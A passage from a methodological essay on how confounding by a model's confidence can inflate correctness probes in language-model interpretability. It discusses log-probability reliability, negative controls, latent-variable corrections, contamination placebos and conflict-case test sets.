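Kumaran, who led the study of contrast and city populations, also investigated with Conmy and colleagues how models arrive at the confidence they state (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, 2026). Their results show how far two measures of confidence can diverge. Most of the experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, on trivia questions.

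The model answered each question and rated its confidence under one prompt. In a second prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked for a rating in one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They converted each category to a number, such as 0.85 for "Highly likely". They also recorded six summaries of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens: the average, lowest, highest, variance, first and last.

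They then predicted the second rating from the log-probabilities alone, and from the log-probabilities and the model's activations together. The activations came from the newline straight after the answer, before the model had read the request for a rating. The increase in explained variance is

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-prob}}$$

The paper's figures come from several different comparisons.

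| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 4.9% | Variance in the first rating that the average log-probability explained |
| 8.4% | Variance in the second rating that the average log-probability explained |
| 10.0% | Variance in the second rating that all six summaries explained |
| 38.0% | Further variance in the second rating that activations at layer 40 explained |
| About 75% | Variance in the rating that activations explained alone, in a regression with a different penalty on large weights |
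| 0.63 | Correlation between the first and second ratings |

The main text describes 38.0% as the variance that the activations explained, but the appendix shows that it is the gain over the six log-probability measures.

If log-probability and the activations both measure a single underlying variable, with log-probability the noisier measure, that variable would have to explain at least as much of the stated confidence as the activations do. The activations explain 38% on top of the 10% that log-probability explains, so the variable would have to explain at least 48%. The reliability of log-probability could then be no higher than 0.10/0.48, or about 0.21. Using the 75% figure instead of 48% lowers this limit to 0.13.

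The comparison favours the activations, because they came from the same prompt as the second rating, while the log-probabilities came from the first rating's prompt. But this probably doesn't explain the gap, since the average log-probability explained even less of the first rating, with which it shared a prompt. A more serious limitation is that all six summaries describe only the tokens in the chosen answer and leave out the probabilities of alternative answers, which entropy would partly capture. The regressions were also linear, so 10% is a lower bound on what token probabilities can explain.

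Average log-probability still predicted correctness, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. A researcher could reasonably choose it as the control for a correctness probe and still leave most of the variation in stated confidence uncontrolled. The probe might then appear to predict correctness beyond confidence because it picks up the internal state that the model uses to rate its confidence.

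### Evidence that the model uses this state

By itself, the 38% would show only that the activations contain extra information about the rating. Kumaran and colleagues used several interventions to test whether the model relies on the information stored at the newline.

The steering direction was the average activation on the 25 questions with the highest confidence minus the average on the 25 with the lowest. The model had answered all these questions correctly, so the direction could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered the confidence, with the largest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final token of the prompt worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the newline, or the one just before the answer, had no effect.

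Next they replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the newline in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the following token recovered none. Replacing the newline's activations with an average, while leaving the answer intact, partly disrupted the ratings.

To test whether the newline held information about the answer's content instead of confidence, the researchers copied its activations from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating on a high-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised the rating on a low-confidence one. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect. This is good evidence that the newline carries confidence in a form that transfers between questions, though other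 properties that vary with confidence, such as how familiar the topic is, could transfer with it.

Finally, they blocked the model from passing information between particular tokens. With a short prompt, preventing the final token from reading the newline changed about 21% of the ratings, while preventing it from reading the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control. With the longer prompt, blocking the direct route from the newline to the final token had no effect beyond the control, but preventing every later token from reading the newline changed 20% of the ratings, so the information probably reached the final token through other tokens.

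The restoration and swap results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B, for Gemma on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and for the reasoning model Magistral Small. In Magistral, however, replacing the newline's activations with an average did not disrupt the ratings, probably because the model's written reasoning held the same information.

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the model uses information at the newline to rate its confidence. They don't show that this information tracks correctness beyond confidence. In a test of a correctness probe, the state at the newline is a confounder, and controlling for log-probability would largely fail to account for it.

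### A difference in meaning

The calculation of log-probability involves no random noise. The same model, prompt and answer give the same result every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so its repeat correlation is 1. A reliability of 0.26 would therefore mean that about a quarter of the variance in log-probability reflects confidence and the rest reflects something else about the answer.

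The measure might be imperfect, for example, because the same answer can be worded in different ways. A model might be certain that the answer is the United Kingdom but give a probability of 0.5 to "UK" and 0.5 to "United Kingdom". The log-probability of either wording is −0.69, the same as if the model had split its probability evenly between two countries, and repeating the calculation would give the same value.

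Repeating a measurement therefore does not always reveal its reliability, meaning the share of its variance that comes from confidence. The critical reliability still applies if the unwanted part of log-probability is unrelated to the probe score and the label. But it may be related to them. For example, questions about countries may be easier than questions about dates, and a probe may detect the topic. Yu and colleagues warn that when measurement errors are related to other important variables, researchers cannot predict the effect of adjustment without knowing how they are related. The bias could be larger or smaller than the formulas suggest, or have the opposite sign.

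The 0.63 for stated confidence needs similar care, because it is a reliability only if we treat the change of prompt as noise that leaves the model's confidence unchanged. The model always chose its most likely reply, so asking twice with an identical prompt would have given the same rating. The two ratings differed because the first prompt placed the instructions about confidence before the question and the second placed them after the answer. It is doubtful that this change added only noise. A stable level of confidence shared by both ratings would explain 63% of the variance in either, but the activations explained about 75% of it. Some of the disagreement between the ratings must therefore reflect the model's state rather than random error.

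### Averaging and combining measures

Davey Smith and Phillips recommended studying fewer people and measuring each of them more than once. If $k$ measurements have the same reliability and unrelated errors, the reliability of their average is

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five ratings, each with a reliability of 0.63, has a reliability of 3.15/3.52, or about 0.89. In the running example, adjusting for that average as a continuous variable lowers the spurious correlation from 0.40 to 0.16, which is still seven standard errors from zero with 2,000 items. Averaging twenty ratings would raise the reliability to 0.97 but still leave a correlation of 0.05. A large study will therefore need to correct for the remaining measurement error as well as average the ratings.

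The repeated ratings should come from prompts that differ in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the wording of the request or the order of the categories. If the ratings share an error, the formula overstates how much of the variance in their average comes from confidence. Suppose 63% of the variance of each rating comes from confidence, 17% from a bias that affects every prompt in the same way, and 20% from independent noise. Two ratings will correlate at 0.80, and the formula will predict a reliability of 0.95 for the average of five. Averaging reduces the noise variance from 0.20 to 0.04 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the share of the average's variance that comes from confidence is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.17 + 0.04), or 0.75.

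Controlling for several kinds of measure at once can reduce this risk if the measures have different weaknesses. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the lowest token log-probability alone explained 10.1% of the variance in stated confidence, and all six summaries together explained 10.0%. The other five added nothing because they described the same few probabilities. By contrast, adding entropy to Carmichael's controls removed a substantial part of the remaining signal. Agreement across samples would be a useful addition to log-probability because a researcher can count "UK" and "United Kingdom" as the same answer.

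### Modelling the error

Two measures can also correct for each other's errors. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ measure confidence with errors that are unrelated to each other, the probe score and the label. Then

$$\frac{r_{PM_1}\,r_{LM_2}}{r_{M_1M_2}} = r_{PC}\,r_{LC}$$

The reliabilities cancel, so the measures don't have to be equally reliable. In the running example, with reliabilities of 0.63 and 0.40, the left side is 0.635 × 0.506/0.502 = 0.64. This equals the correlation between the probe score and the label, so confidence explains all of that correlation.

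Latent-variable models generalise this idea. They treat confidence as an unobserved variable that affects all its measures, and they estimate the errors in those measures together with confidence's links to the probe score and the label. Westfall and Yarkoni tested the approach on data from 604 people who had completed two personality questionnaires. Both questionnaires were meant to measure three of the same traits, including extraversion. In ordinary regressions, the two versions of a trait still seemed to predict many behaviours independently of each other, but this almost never happened with a latent-variable model.

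Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, compared this kind of model with a randomised benchmark. In the original experiment, people said whether they would prefer training in mathematics or vocabulary, and the researchers then assigned them to one at random. Keeping only those who got their preference created a dataset in which people had, in effect, chosen their own training. In the randomised experiment, the estimated effect of mathematics training on a later test was 0.76 points. Regression on the self-selected data, adjusting for total scores on a 12-question pretest, gave 1.24. A model that estimated mathematical ability, the choice of training and the test result together gave 0.73.

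This is one dataset, and the close match could be partly luck. Perrett and Kanopka also found in simulations that scores from a 100-question test left some bias, while the joint model left none. But the simulated data had the same linear relationships that the model assumed. They acknowledge that the method relies on strong assumptions like this, so a sudden rise in errors at very high confidence could make its estimates wrong.

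Latent-variable models also need more data, because uncertainty about the confounder makes the estimate less precise. Westfall and Yarkoni estimated the sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation when confounding is strong.

| True partial correlation | Perfect measure | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
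| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | Tens of thousands |

A researcher with only one measure of confidence has to assume its reliability, but can repeat the analysis over a range of assumed values. Westfall and Yarkoni did this to test whether agreeableness scores from two questionnaires each predicted drug use beyond the other. Both scores were significant only if their reliabilities were assumed to be at least 0.92. The estimated reliabilities were 0.73 and 0.79, so the data did not support the claim that each score added to the other's prediction.

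### Adding noise in order to remove it

In simulation-extrapolation, the researcher adds noise to the measure, records how the estimate changes, and extends the trend back to where the measure would have no noise. In the running example, where the reliability is 0.63, the partial correlation starts at 0.40. Doubling the error variance raises the correlation to 0.49, and tripling the variance raises it to 0.53.

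The answer depends on the curve that the researcher draws through these points. A quadratic curve gives 0.25 at zero noise, which would look like a real signal. The correct curve is

$$r = \frac{0.64\,e}{0.36 + e}$$

where $e$ is the error variance divided by the variance of confidence, and it gives zero. The researcher also has to know how much error the measure started with. Miles and colleagues mention a version of the method that requires the error to be normally distributed, with a variance that is known or that the researcher can estimate accurately. For log-probability, repeated calculations would give an error variance of zero, so the method would make no correction.

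Miles and colleagues developed a test that needs neither a second measure nor a known reliability. It assumes that the probe score rises linearly with true confidence, with slope $\alpha$. If the probe adds nothing to confidence, then $P - \alpha C^*$ should be unrelated to the label at the correct slope. It should also be unrelated to the product of the label and another variable measured without error, such as question length, after adjustment for that variable. If no single slope meets both conditions, the test rejects the hypothesis that the probe adds nothing to confidence.

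In simulations with reliabilities from 50% to 100%, this test kept false positives close to 5%. When the researchers deliberately used the wrong curve for the error-free variable, the rate rose to between 71% and 96%. A more elaborate version of the test stayed near 5% as long as one of its two models was right. The test has less power when the measure is imperfect. At a reliability of 50%, it detected an effect 80% of the time only if the effect was three times as large as the one needed with a perfect measure. The test also requires the measurement error to be unrelated to the label. Log-probability would violate that condition if, for example, answers with several possible wordings were right more often than others.

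## Run negative controls that share the confounding

A negative control is a stand-in for the probe or the label that shares the suspected bias but cannot show the claimed effect. If the analysis finds an effect anyway, that effect must come from bias or chance. Laboratory scientists use the same logic when they repeat an experiment without the active ingredient. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with popularising the term in epidemiology.

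An epidemiologist can replace either the outcome or the exposure (the suspected cause). A negative-control outcome must meet two conditions:

1. The exposure does not affect it.
2. It has the same sources of bias as the real outcome.

A negative-control exposure must have no effect on the outcome and share the biases of the real exposure. For a probe, the score corresponds to the exposure and the label to the outcome.

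Researchers often neglect the condition that a negative control must share the bias of the variable it replaces. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% explained why the control should meet this condition, and 43.5% did not say which type of bias the control was meant to address.

### Influenza vaccine before the influenza season

Many studies had found that older people who received the influenza vaccine were much less likely to die during the influenza season. In *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), Jackson and colleagues checked whether this was also true when little influenza was circulating. They studied 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years.

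| Period | Risk of death, vaccinated relative to unvaccinated (95% interval) | Risk of hospitalisation for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the influenza season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 |

The vaccine can't have cut deaths by 61% before influenza arrived, so the likely explanation is that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. Jackson and colleagues also adjusted for the diagnoses in people's medical records, which moved every estimate further from 1. Without the control, readers might have concluded from the adjusted estimates that the vaccine worked even better than it first appeared. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* reports the same pattern among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba, where adjustment again increased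 the estimated benefit.

The result before the season reveals a bias, but dividing it out doesn't give the vaccine's true effect. The division gives 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, which would mean the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. More plausibly, the bias was weaker by the time the season began. If it faded steadily, its value midway between the other two periods would be about √(0.39 × 0.74) = 0.54, close to the observed 0.56.

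Researchers have also disputed whether the period before influenza season is a valid control. *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reports that Hak and colleagues suggested some influenza circulates outside the season, so the vaccine could have a real effect then. But when Wong and colleagues used a method that imitates random assignment, the off-season benefit disappeared, which supports bias as the explanation.

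A negative control can also test an adjustment. MDedge reports that in a 2008 study, also led by Jackson, vaccinated people appeared to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the season. Controlling for frailty and illness removed essentially all of this difference, which gave the researchers a reason to trust the same adjustment during the season. A probing researcher could test an adjustment for confidence in the same way, by checking whether it brings the probe's association with a negative control to zero.

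### Why a null result can mislead

A control can show no association even when bias is present. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose confidence and answer length are uncorrelated, and a probe score correlates 0.5 with each. If a control label correlates 0.5 with confidence and −0.5 with length, its correlation with the probe score is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

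The control may also share the bias to a smaller degree. In the running example, where the real label correlates 0.8 with confidence, five bins leave a spurious correlation of 0.155. A control label that correlates only 0.2 with confidence would leave 0.026, about one standard error with 2,000 items, so the researcher would probably miss the bias in the control even though it is large in the main result. Bots and colleagues recommend stating in advance what will count as a null result. For a probe, that statement should include how strongly the control label depends on confidence.

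Measurement error can bias the comparison between a real exposure and a control exposure. Studies of smoking in pregnancy, for example, use the father's smoking as a control for the mother's, but mothers often report both and may remember their own smoking more accurately. Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017), in *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, simulated a case in which neither exposure affected the outcome and both shared a confounder. With perfect measurement, both had a spurious coefficient of 0.140. When 10% of the control's values were wrong, its coefficient fell to 0.093, so the real exposure seemed to have an effect of its own.

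The same thing can happen with probes. If a control probe correlates 0.6 with confidence, its correlation with the label in the running example is 0.48, compared with 0.64 for the real probe. The real probe's correlation is 0.16 higher only because it measures confidence better.

### Random labels

Several checks in probing studies resemble negative controls, but most of them don't share the confounding by confidence.

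| Control | Replaces | Unable to show the claimed signal? | Shares the confounding by confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Label | Yes | No |
| Probe on an untrained model | Probe | Yes | No, except through the wording of the text |
| Text-only classifier | Probe | Not if it reads the answer | Only the part that the text reveals |
| Probe on another model | Probe | Only for signals specific to the first model | Shares question difficulty, but not the first model's own confidence |
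| Correctness of another attempt | Label | Yes, if the attempts are independent | Shares confidence about the question, but not about the particular answer |
| Labels simulated from confidence | Label | Yes | Yes, as far as the measure captures it |

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to find out how much a probe could memorise. *Probes and Validity* describes a common version in which every word type gets a random label, so "dog" might always be in category 3 and "run" always in category 8. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

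Random labels are unrelated to confidence, so they can't reveal confounding by it. In the running example, the probe's within-bin correlation would be about zero with random labels and 0.155 with the real ones. The probe would look selective even though the whole difference came from confidence.

Random labels are still useful for finding errors in the procedure. *To See or To Please* (2026) used them to check probes that classified, with at least 99% accuracy, whether a vision-language model had received the real image. With random labels on 1,000 items, average accuracy was between 47.8% and 48.6% in the three models tested. The procedure therefore could not separate arbitrary groups of activations, but the real groups might still have differed in several ways.

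Researchers can build a random label that shares some of the confounding. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used categories of words as the real labels and categories of random tokens with similar frequency, length and vector norm, among other features, as controls. A control for a correctness probe could match fake right answers to real ones on confidence, though matching within wide bins would lose the confounding inside each bin.

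### Untrained models and text-only classifiers

A model with random weights stores no facts, so a probe on its activations can use only the input text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares sentiment probes on BERT, an early language model, with probes on 100 copies of BERT that have random weights. Using many copies shows how much the baseline varies from one set of random weights to another.

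Features from untrained models can score well above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports scores of 0.60 to 0.68 for features found in three untrained models, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in the trained versions. It attributes the untrained models' scores to similarities between input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. Random layers scramble these vectors but preserve some of their information.

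An untrained model has no meaningful confidence in its answers. A probe that tracks only the trained model's confidence would therefore easily beat a baseline probe trained on an untrained model, unless that confidence could be predicted from the wording of the questions.

A text-only classifier is a tougher baseline because it can learn which words and patterns predict correctness. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares a correctness probe with a classifier that uses eleven features of the model's written reasoning, such as how often it backtracks and where the final answer appears. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both sizes of model, while the classifier had 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided beforehand to require a lead of 0.05 before concluding that the probe used information in the activations.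 Its lead was statistically significant but smaller than that. Adding the probe score to the text features still improved the predictions, so the probe supplied information that those eleven features lacked.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that ten features of the visible answer can match or beat probes on the activations. This undermines the claim that the activations hold information missing from the answer, but it doesn't mean that the probes track the wrong property. A classifier that reads the answer text may also detect correctness, because the text can reveal a real mistake. Such a classifier is therefore not a valid negative control, which must be unable to show the claimed effect.

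The same study also includes a task in which the text of the proposed answer doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant follows a series of moves on a grid, and the model is given a proposed final position. The wrong positions are correct answers to other problems, so a classifier given only the proposed position scores exactly 0.500. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for a margin based on the model's output. The wording of the answer can't explain the probe's higher score, but the probe might still be a better measure of the model's confidence than the margin is.

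Comparing a probe with a weak text classifier makes the probe look better than it is. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore uses the best of three text-only observers as its baseline: the same model, a stronger model and a classifier trained on visible outputs. *Structured but Silent* (2026) instead tests probes on misleading text. Its probes predict which capabilities a request calls for, and on 220 deceptively worded requests they beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. They also beat a classifier based on sentence embeddings, which capture more of the meaning, so simple word cues are unlikely to explain the probes' success.

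### Another model's activations

Suppose a probe on Llama's activations predicts whether Llama will answer a question correctly. If a probe on Qwen's activations predicts Llama's correctness equally well, the first probe may be detecting a property of the question rather than anything specific to Llama.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three datasets of factual questions and two of mathematics. The probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model answered. On the full test sets, the model's own activations had an advantage on factual questions for only one of the three models, and on mathematics for none.

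However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. A probe that detects whether Qwen's answer is correct will therefore predict Llama's correctness fairly well, even if Llama's activations contain information that Qwen's lack. To reduce this problem, Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other was wrong.

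On the factual questions, each model's own activations now had a small advantage on every dataset. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the advantage for the original three models was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged across layers. In mathematics there was still no consistent advantage.

The factual result is evidence of information specific to each model, but its size is hard to interpret. If Llama is right on exactly those test questions that Qwen gets wrong, a probe that has learned to use Qwen's confidence will tend to predict incorrectly. Some of the advantage of Llama's own activations could come from this tendency. Even then, some models' activations would have to contain model-specific information, because probes that read only the difficulty of the question would not have it.

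More importantly for a claim that a probe tracks one property beyond another, the model-specific information could be confidence. Ashuach and colleagues include "reasoning confidence" among the private states their test could detect. Another model's activations are also confounded by question difficulty, but not by the first model's confidence, so the test can rule out difficulty much better than it can rule out confidence.

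To test how much the probes could learn from a question's topic, they also reduced each question to its names and nouns, gave this list to the model, and trained probes on the resulting activations. These probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance on factual questions, but performed at chance on one set of school arithmetic problems.

Researchers use a similar control when they train models to predict their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on data about themselves and on the same kind of data about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the experiment found no evidence that the models had special access to their own states.

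A researcher who samples several answers to each question can instead replace the label with the correctness of a separate answer. Suppose a probe reads activations from the first answer and predicts that answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 within confidence bins. If it predicts the second answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.61, almost all of its signal is about the question. If the second AUROC is 0.5, the probe tracks something about the first answer, which could be its correctness or the model's confidence in it.

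### A placebo for a contamination probe

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used a negative control built from real data to test for contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in a model's training data. The test uses a probe to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model is unlikely to have seen. If the probe succeeds, the model may have memorised the suspect questions, or the two sets may differ in topic or style.

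Braun first measured how well a classifier could distinguish the sets without using the model under test. The classifier used the words and characters in each item, simple statistics such as length, raw token embeddings, and likelihoods from a separate model. On WikiMIA, where the suspect texts are older than the reference texts, it was 86% accurate. Braun therefore drew no conclusion about contamination from that dataset. On two parts of the Pile, a large training corpus with a held-out portion, accuracy was between 49% and 52%, so the sets were well matched.

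Subtracting this baseline's accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives when the baseline has many features. In simulations without contamination, a test based on that difference gave false positives 3% of the time when the baseline had 96 features, 53% with 400 and 99% with 1,200. The larger baselines were less accurate because they had more weights to estimate from the same number of items. A large text-only baseline could make a correctness probe look good for the same reason.

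Braun's alternative is a placebo, made by splitting the reference set into two groups that differ in their surface features. The model should have seen neither group, so memorisation can't explain why a probe separates them. Braun chose the split so that the two groups were about as easy to distinguish at the embedding layer as the real sets. The test statistic is

$$T = \sum_\ell w_\ell\,\big(A_\ell - A_\ell^{\text{placebo}}\big), \qquad \sum_\ell w_\ell = 0$$

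where $A_\ell$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $\ell$. Since the weights sum to zero, adding the same amount to the accuracy at every layer doesn't change $T$. The test therefore depends on how accuracy changes from layer to layer, compared with the same changes in the placebo. In one simulation where surface differences became easier to detect in later layers, the placebo reduced false positives from 72% to 5%.

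The most informative real test used a model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with a random selection of questions. Because the selection was random, the questions left out formed an ideal reference set. Braun ran four tests, varying whether the questions were repeated 7 or 50 times in training and whether the probe read part or all of each item. One test with 7 repetitions was significant (p = 0.0075). More repetition should have produced a stronger signal, but neither test with 50 repetitions was significant.

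The placebo was also unreliable. When Braun repeated the split with eight random seeds, the correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test's null distribution. Including this variation raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Subtracting a negative control as if its value were exact can therefore create a false finding, even when the control is well designed.

Braun also recommends splitting the reference set at random 20 times and running the whole analysis on each split. Because the splits are random, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. This is a good check for programming errors and faulty statistics, but a random split doesn't reproduce the surface differences between the real sets.

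### Labels simulated from confidence

For a correctness probe, the researcher can create a label that depends only on confidence. The following procedure is a proposal based on the methods above, not an established test.

1. Train the probe on one set of questions and score the answers to another set.
2. In the second set, fit a spline that predicts the chance of a right answer from measured confidence.
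3. Give each answer a fake label drawn from its predicted chance. If the spline predicts 0.74, the fake label is "right" with probability 0.74.
4. Run the binned analysis with the original probe scores, the original bins and the fake labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a thousand times and compare the results with the result for the real labels.

The average result for the fake labels estimates how much within-bin signal confounding by measured confidence would produce alone. The p-value is

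$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{fake results} \ge \text{real result}\}}{1 + 1000}$$

In the running example with a perfect measure of confidence and five bins, the fake labels follow $L' = 0.8C + 0.6E'$, where $E'$ is fresh noise. Their average within-bin correlation with the probe score is 0.155, the same as for the real labels, so the control correctly shows no evidence of a signal beyond confidence. When the true partial correlation is 0.2, the average within-bin correlation is 0.32 for the real labels and still about 0.155 for the fake ones. With 2,000 items, that difference is more than seven standard errors. Unlike shuffling labels within bins, this procedure preserves the confounding inside the bins.

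The researcher should not retrain the probe on the fake labels, because the new probe would be trained to read confidence and could do so better than the original. If the activations contained confidence exactly, the retrained probe would have a within-bin correlation of 0.39, so the real signal of 0.32 would look smaller than what confounding alone could produce.

The control depends on the curve fitted in step 2. In the earlier example, where the probe score and the label both have a curved relationship with confidence, a straight-line fit would produce fake labels with an average partial correlation of zero, even though confounding produces 0.21. The fitted curve is also an estimate, like Braun's placebo, so refitting it to resampled data before each draw would account for some of its uncertainty.

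A noisy measure of confidence is a bigger problem, because fake labels drawn from it contain only the confounding that it captures. The researcher can expose the rest by drawing the labels from one measure and creating the bins from another. The table gives the within-bin correlations in the running example for measures with a reliability of 0.63 and unrelated errors.

| Labels (five bins) | Perfect measure | Reliability 0.63 |
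|---|---|---|
| Real labels, no signal beyond confidence | 0.155 | 0.44 |
| Fake labels from the measure used for binning | 0.155 | 0.065 |
| Fake labels from a different measure | 0.155 | 0.24 |

With noisy measures, the basic control attributes only 0.065 of the correlation to confounding, when all 0.44 comes from confidence. The version with two measures gives 0.24, so binning on one measure doesn't remove the confounding captured by the other. That figure is still too low because the labels also come from a noisy measure. If that measure were perfect, the result would be the full 0.44.

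A positive result from this two-measure control is therefore more informative than a null one. The measures should also be of different kinds, because the result would drop back to 0.065 if they shared all their errors.

### Calibrating p-values with many controls

With dozens of negative controls, a researcher can estimate the size of the association that bias typically produces and test the real result against it. Schuemie and colleagues developed this method for drug safety studies. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* reports that one of their controls, in a comparison of two blood thinners, was ingrown nails, which neither drug should cause. Bots and colleagues report that the original work used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another.

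The usual null hypothesis is that the estimate would be zero apart from random error. Calibration replaces the zero with a normal distribution fitted to the estimates for the negative controls. If its mean is $\mu$, its standard deviation (excluding sampling error) is $\tau$, and the real estimate $\hat\theta$ has a standard error of $s$, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\hat\theta - \mu}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + s^2}}$$

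Suppose the within-bin correlations of forty control labels with the probe score average 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.04. In the running example, the probe's result is 0.155, with a standard error of 0.022. The ordinary test gives a $z$ of about 7, but the calibrated test gives 0.035/0.046 = 0.77, with a p-value of 0.44. In the version with a real signal, the result of 0.32 would still be significant under the calibrated test, with a $z$ of 4.4.

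Finding forty suitable labels for a probe is much harder than finding forty diseases that a drug doesn't cause. One option is to use whether each of forty other models answers the same questions correctly. But the confounder those labels share would mainly be question difficulty, and models that tend to fail on the same questions would provide far fewer than forty independent controls.

If the controls contain too little of the bias, calibration gives false reassurance. Suppose the correlations for the forty labels average only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The probe that reads only confidence would then have a calibrated $z$ of 3.5 and a p-value of 0.0004. Bots and colleagues warn that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when the controls don't represent the bias in the main result. Calibration also makes real effects harder to detect, because it adds the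 variation among the controls to the uncertainty of the estimate.

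## Build test cases in which the property and confidence disagree

Adjusting for an imperfect measure of confidence leaves some confounding, which usually makes the probe look better than it is. A researcher can instead test the probe on conflict cases, which are confident wrong answers and unconfident right ones. Correctness and confidence predict opposite scores for these answers, so a probe that tracks confidence will rank the wrong ones higher. Confounding by confidence then lowers the AUROC, which makes a score above 0.5 much harder to attribute to confidence. The semantic reading of the claim that a probe tracks correctness beyond confidence needs this kind of evidence.

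### Four kinds of answer

To find conflict cases, the researcher records whether each answer is right and whether the model endorses it, for example by replying "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct.

| Answer | Score if the probe tracks correctness | Score if the probe tracks confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right and endorsed | High | High |
| Right but rejected | High | Low |
| Wrong but endorsed | Low | High |
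| Wrong and rejected | Low | Low |

The running example shows how much the choice of answers matters. The top half of $L$ counts as right, and the top half of $C$ counts as endorsed. The probe tracks only confidence, and its approximate AUROC for correctness is as follows.

| Answers in the test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All answers | 0.80 |
| Endorsed answers only | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers of all four kinds | 0.62 |
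| Conflict cases only | 0.25 |

Testing only on answers the model endorses is the same as using one of two wide confidence bins, so much of the confounding remains. Using equal numbers of all four combinations of right or wrong and endorsed or rejected makes correctness and endorsement uncorrelated, but the model is still more confident in right answers than wrong ones within both the endorsed and rejected groups. Only the conflict cases, which pair right answers the model rejects with wrong answers it endorses, make confidence higher for the wrong answers.

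An AUROC below 0.5 on the conflict cases shows that confidence dominates the probe's score, but the probe may still carry information about the property beyond confidence. In the version of the example with a true partial correlation of 0.2, the AUROC is about 0.35. The partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 to bring the AUROC above 0.5.

Measurement error can also make a confidence-only probe seem to track something more. If the researcher sorts answers by a noisy measure of confidence, some right answers labeled "unconfident" are confident ones. As the measure's reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.63 to 0.4, the confidence-only probe's AUROC on the conflict cases rises from about 0.40 to 0.50 to 0.61. The last value would look like a signal beyond confidence. In this example, the test avoids this error only if the measure correlates more strongly with confidence than $L$ does.

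Stricter thresholds help. If the reliability is 0.63 and the researcher keeps only answers whose measured confidence is more than one standard deviation from the average, the AUROC falls back to about 0.25. However, conflict cases drop from 28% of all answers to about 4%.

### Collecting the cases

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) used a five-step procedure to build conflict cases for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The cases came from 5,549 mathematics problems and 17,856 questions about which actor played a given film character.

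1. Sample eight answers to each question.
2. Keep the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and pick one of each at random.
3. Ask the model, separately for each answer, whether it believes the answer is correct, and record the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".
4. Keep the pair only if each probability is at most 0.3 (rejected) or at least 0.7 (endorsed).
5. Record the activations at the last token of the answer, before the model reads the request for a judgement.

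The number of conflict cases varied widely. Llama 3.1 8B produced 2,146 from about 143,000 sampled answers to the film questions, while OLMo 3 7B produced 249 from the same number of answers. The mix of wrong but endorsed answers and right but rejected ones also varied. Qwen 2.5 7B produced 1,719 of the first kind and 168 of the second in mathematics, while Llama produced 293 and 1,853 on the film questions.

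An easier method is to insert an answer into the conversation as if the model had written it. Lu did this with multiple-choice questions, which guarantees both right and wrong answers. But because the model did not generate these answers, the results may not carry over to answers it does generate.

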